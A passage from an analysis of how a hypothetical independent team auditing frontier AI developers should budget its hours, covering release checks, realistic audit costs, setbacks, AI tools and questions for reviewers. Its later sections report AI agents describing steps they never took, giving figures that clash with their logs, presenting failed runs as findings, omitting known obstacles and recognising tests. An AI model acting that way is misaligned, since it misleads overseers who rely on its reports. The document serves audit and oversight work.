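Most of the savings come from release checks. The team gives a full 400-hour check to the year's five most important releases and to two of the other ten, chosen at random. The remaining eight get a 25-hour check, in which an auditor reads the developer's safety report, compares it with the previous one and reruns a single test. The 15 checks take 3,000 hours instead of 6,000. The team also shortens its policy, security and internal-use reviews, but still does all of them at every developer.

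| Duty | Hours planned | Staff drop what has no deadline | Team reserves hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-policy reviews | 2,500 | 2,000 (4 of 5 developers) | 1,500 (all 5, shortened) |
| Release checks | 6,000 | 6,000 (all 15 in full) | 3,000 (7 in full, 8 brief) |
| Security reviews | 3,000 | 1,800 (3 of 5 developers) | 2,500 (all 5, shortened) |
| Reviews of internal AI use | 2,500 | 500 (1 of 5 developers) | 2,000 (all 5, shortened) |
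| Follow-up checks | 1,500 | 500 (10 of 30) | 1,500 (all 30) |
| Incident intake | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Writing up results | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Urgent investigations | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |

Both responses leave 5,000 hours of routine work undone, but the damage differs. Suppose one in ten of the less important releases has a serious fault, and that a full check would find half of those faults and a brief one a tenth. Giving eight of these releases brief checks would then miss about 0.3 faults a year that full checks would find. Dropping 20 follow-up checks instead would leave five known faults in place, if a quarter of the faults had not been fixed. Doing those follow-up checks takes 1,000 hours, while full checks on the eight releases would take another 3,000.

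The result depends on the team knowing which releases are important, and version numbers are a poor guide to that. Claude Fable 5.2 looks like a minor update to Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but it scored 69.9 percent on one test of coding by AI agents, up from 56.3, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog post on OpenAI's safety report, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The team should sort releases by what changed in the model's abilities and safeguards, and require evidence from any developer that argues for a lower class.

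The random draw is harder than it is for food plants, because in January nobody has a list of the year's releases. Someone outside the team could draw two numbers from one to ten and keep them sealed. If the numbers are three and eight, the third and eighth of the less important releases get a full check. Neither the developers nor the auditors know that a release has been chosen until it arrives.

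The team can't learn much from two draws a year about whether it is sorting releases correctly. Even if all six draws over three years came back clean, nearly four in ten of the less important releases could still have serious faults. The draw is still worthwhile because it stops a developer from counting on a brief check.

The team should enter each brief check in its record of missed work as partly completed and list the skipped tests. If only one investigation arrives, the team will have 2,500 hours free. It should first spend 1,000 of them restoring security and internal-use reviews to their full length, then use the other 1,500 to turn four brief release checks into full ones.

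### Whether the hours are realistic

Published proposals suggest that 400 hours is too little for a release check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of audit, according to how far readers can trust the conclusions:

- At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and take most of what the developer tells them on trust.
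- The second level takes months. Auditors also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, read internal records and interview staff, but could still miss deliberate concealment.
- The third is an engagement lasting several years, with access to everything.
- The fourth adds continuous checks designed to catch a developer that is actively trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and his co-authors consider it infeasible today.

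They recommend the first level for all leading developers and, soon, the second level for the most advanced. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. If an auditor's hour costs $300, including overheads, a first-level audit would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and a second-level audit at least 3,300. At that rate, the hypothetical team's release check would cost $120,000. An hour would have to cost $750 for the check to reach $300,000, the bottom of the first-level range.

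The two aren't quite the same, because a first-level audit includes interviews about how the company is run, which the team covers in its policy reviews, and the fee may also pay for computing. It is fairer to count everything the team does at one developer. The full routine schedule takes 3,600 hours per developer, or $1.08 million, which is about the minimum for one second-level audit. After two investigations, the schedule falls to 2,600 hours, or $780,000. The team can therefore offer something between a first-level and a second-level audit, and shouldn't claim more in its reports.

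If a full release check took 1,000 hours, the 3,000 hours in the reserved plan would cover only three releases. The team should record how many hours its first few checks take and revise the plan by spring.

The other estimates are easier to defend. The 500 hours for a review of internal use fall between the 240 that METR and Redwood Research spent testing OpenAI's monitoring and the 720 assumed earlier for a complete review of that kind. Yearly policy reviews match what Homewood and colleagues suggest for developers that want more than a minimal review. They also describe turning the policy into a list of specific controls and checking each one, which makes the review easy to shorten. If the list has 50 controls at eight hours each, plus 100 hours of preparation, the review takes 500 hours. With 300 hours, the team can check 25 controls, choosing those that matter most or have changed, along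 with a few at random. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review takes longer when the relevant information is scattered across a company's departments, so the first one at each developer will probably overrun.

Fifteen releases a year is almost certainly too low an estimate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a roundup of a single week in November 2026, includes new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Baidu and Thinking Machines Lab. Some were cheap or specialized models that might need little checking. Still, if the five developers made 25 releases instead of 15, full checks of the extra ten would take 4,000 hours and brief checks 250, so the sorting rule matters more as the number of releases grows.

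More hours also won't fix every weakness in the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford University, adds that results vary more as the test expands from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Reviews of internal use involve those larger systems. An auditor with 100 spare hours would probably learn more by testing in a second, more realistic setting than by repeating the first test.

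The schedule also includes no continuous checks on how models in use behave. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to how fast things change: once or twice a year for a developer's management and security, after each release or serious incident, and continuously for the behavior of models in use. The team's finding about a model could be out of date within weeks if the developer changes the safeguards, so each report should name the version and settings it covers and expire when either changes.

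Finally, the team may not have 1,500 usable hours per person. The food investigators in the earlier example had 1,250, which would give the team 15,000 hours in total. Two investigations would then leave 44 percent of its routine work undone instead of 28 percent.

### Three setbacks

If urgent cases arrive independently at an average of two a year, the team will have three or more investigations in about one year out of three.

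The third case takes another 2,500 hours, leaving 10,500 for routine work. The team could free the 2,500 hours without using the reserve by postponing all five policy reviews, which saves 1,500 hours, and cutting the five most important release checks from 400 hours each to 200, which saves 1,000. Policies change more slowly than models, so a late policy review is likely to do less harm than a missed security review. But the postponed reviews come first the following year, and managers shouldn't be able to postpone them again. Shortening the release checks is more worrying, and the director might reasonably use some reserved hours instead, as long as the decision is recorded.

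Losing two specialists does more damage than the lost hours alone. Suppose only three of the twelve auditors can lead security work, and two of them leave at the end of June. If all three had stayed, they would have had 4,500 hours between them. The work needs 4,000, with 2,500 for the security reviews and 750 for each of the two investigations.

The team loses 1,500 hours, or 8 percent of its total. But the remaining specialist has 750 hours in the second half of the year, and a second investigation would take all of them. If the team had spread its security reviews evenly over the year, half of them would go undone, and nine colleagues with other skills couldn't do them.

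The best protection is to do security reviews early. Even with an investigation under way, three specialists could finish three of the five reviews by July. The team could then hire an outside firm for the other two, for about $300,000 (1,000 hours at $300 an hour). The contract needs to be in place before anyone resigns. Brundage and colleagues point out that security testing, unlike most AI auditing, has an established market of outside firms, but they would still make the lead auditor responsible for the result.

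The third setback is a developer that delays access. Suppose its security and internal-use reviews are due in September, but it doesn't let the auditors in until January. That frees 900 hours. It would be better for the team to spend them on next year's reviews of the other four developers, which leaves the same number of hours for the late developer in January. If the team spent them on deeper reviews of those four instead, the developer that delayed would get less scrutiny than the ones that cooperated.

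The delay is itself evidence. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, and that 40 percent of developers with a fault delay access, compared with 20 percent of those without one. After a delay, the chance of a fault rises to 18 percent:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 18%

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors may do.

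Some of a developer's reasons for refusing access are adequate. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data held by the bank Capital One. The team can address such concerns by offering to work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops. If the developer still refuses, security probably isn't the reason.

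Auditors can also lack full access even when the developer hasn't refused it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters blocked some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. An auditor who didn't notice the switch to a weaker model could spend 400 hours measuring a mixture of two models. Auditors should confirm on the first day which model is answering, and have the developer turn the filters off for part of the test.

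Timely access is possible, since the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group tested Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But the pledge is voluntary, and NPR found that without uniform rules the companies have much more power than the evaluators.

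### How much AI tools can help

The team could use AI to read documents, run tests and draft reports. The time saved depends on how often the AI gets a task right and how long a person takes to check its work.

Suppose an auditor would need three hours for a task. Setting up an AI agent and checking its answer takes one hour, and if the answer is wrong the auditor has to do the whole task by hand. With a success rate of *p*, the average time is

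1 + 3 × (1 − p) hours

The tool saves time only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At that rate, a task would take 2.6 hours on average, a saving of 13 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which would cut the time by almost half. Their success rate was 25 percent when writing the software that serves models to users, so using the tool for that would take longer than doing the work by hand.

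These calculations assume that the auditor catches every wrong answer. If the auditor misses one in five, then at a 46 percent success rate, about 19 percent of accepted answers will be wrong. The average time would also fall to 2.3 hours because the auditor would redo fewer tasks, which would make careless checking look efficient.

The best evidence on how well AI does realistic office work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested AI on its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers count that as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

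A newer round in November covered GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 82 percent. Fable's score is a large gain on October's best, so a team that rejects a tool for some task should try again every few months. Epoch has already partly automated one job, making basic charts.

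In auditing, unlike chart-making, the important facts are often scattered. The AA-Briefcase benchmark imitates this with projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, since superseded, did best but met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed relevant files, while stronger ones covered the obvious points but missed details that emerge only from comparing several documents. An auditor needs those details to find gaps between a developer's policy and its practice.

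Fable 5 cost a little over $31 per task, about as much as six minutes of an auditor's time at $300 an hour. The team can therefore afford to run a tool several times on the same files, but it is short of people to check the results.

The tools are most useful for adding checks that nobody would otherwise make. An agent could rerun the same 200 test questions on every public model each night and alert an auditor when the answers change, which would fill part of the gap in continuous monitoring. It could also read all 30 of the year's follow-up files for faults that recur at several developers. A false alarm from either check would take up about an hour of an auditor's time. A missed problem would leave the team no worse off than if it had not run the check, provided nobody treats a night without alerts as a clean audit.

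### What people must still check

The most basic check is whether the tool did the work it describes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems each, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check, Inc. Russia reported. Most often, the systems described steps they hadn't taken. They also gave figures that contradicted their own logs. An auditor should therefore get the raw log of every test from the computer that ran it and compare the log with the tool's summary.

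The Carnegie Mellon study also shows why a second AI model isn't a sufficient check. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and wrote 11 of the 21 that passed. It may well have been the best system, but human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, and Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

Auditors also need to examine failed tests before drawing conclusions from them. In Epoch AI's October trial, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in one experiment, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In an audit, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look incapable. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, saw a similar gap between results and claims. Agents that tried to invent a new training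 method achieved at most 15 percent of the improvement human researchers had achieved, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Newer models are not necessarily more candid. Thezvi notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. This is a problem for any audit, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. People need to judge whether a test is enough like real work for a good result to mean anything.

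When a tool finds no problems in a set of documents, an auditor should read a random sample of them. If the auditor reads 60 and finds no missed problem, the tool is unlikely to have missed one in more than about 5 percent of the documents. At ten minutes each, that takes ten hours. The sample won't reveal problems that only show up across several documents, so the auditor should also trace one or two important decisions through every file that mentions them.

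The leading models come from the companies under audit, which complicates the team's choice of AI tools. Using Anthropic's model to audit Anthropic creates a conflict of interest, and using it to audit OpenAI may mean sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. The team could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best of these are six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. That lag is acceptable for sorting documents but less so for testing a developer's defenses.

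People should still conduct the interviews, decide what counts as a serious fault and reach the final conclusion. A developer's employees may tell an auditor in person what they wouldn't write down, and Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with their own managers. A person also has to sign the report and answer for it.

### Questions for an outside reviewer

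An outside reviewer with only a day to spend on the team should pick one finished review at random and trace it from the published conclusion back to the raw logs and interview notes. With more time, the reviewer could ask:

- How many reviews came due this year under their original dates, and how many did auditors finish in full?
- Which developer has gone longest without a review of its internal AI use, and who agreed to the delay?
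- When did an urgent case last take reserved hours? If the answer is never, despite three investigations, someone may have taken them without recording it.
- Who drew the random release checks, and did the auditors carry out every one?
- How many hours did each full release check take? A steady fall could mean better tools or skipped steps, and the test logs should show which.
- For a model that passed, what could the auditors not see? Were the developer's filters on, and is the version they tested still the one in use?
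- Choose a fault that the team has marked as fixed. What did an auditor see that proves it, apart from a letter from the developer?
- Which conclusions relied on an AI tool, who made the tool, and who checked its work against the logs?
- Whose resignation would stop a whole category of work, and what contract or training is in place for that day?
- How long did each developer take to grant access, and what did the team do about the slowest?
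- Do any auditors own shares in a developer, or expect to work for one? Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that both can make an assessor less critical without any outright fraud.
- Which serious faults have been open for more than six months, and has the team told anyone with the power to force a repair?
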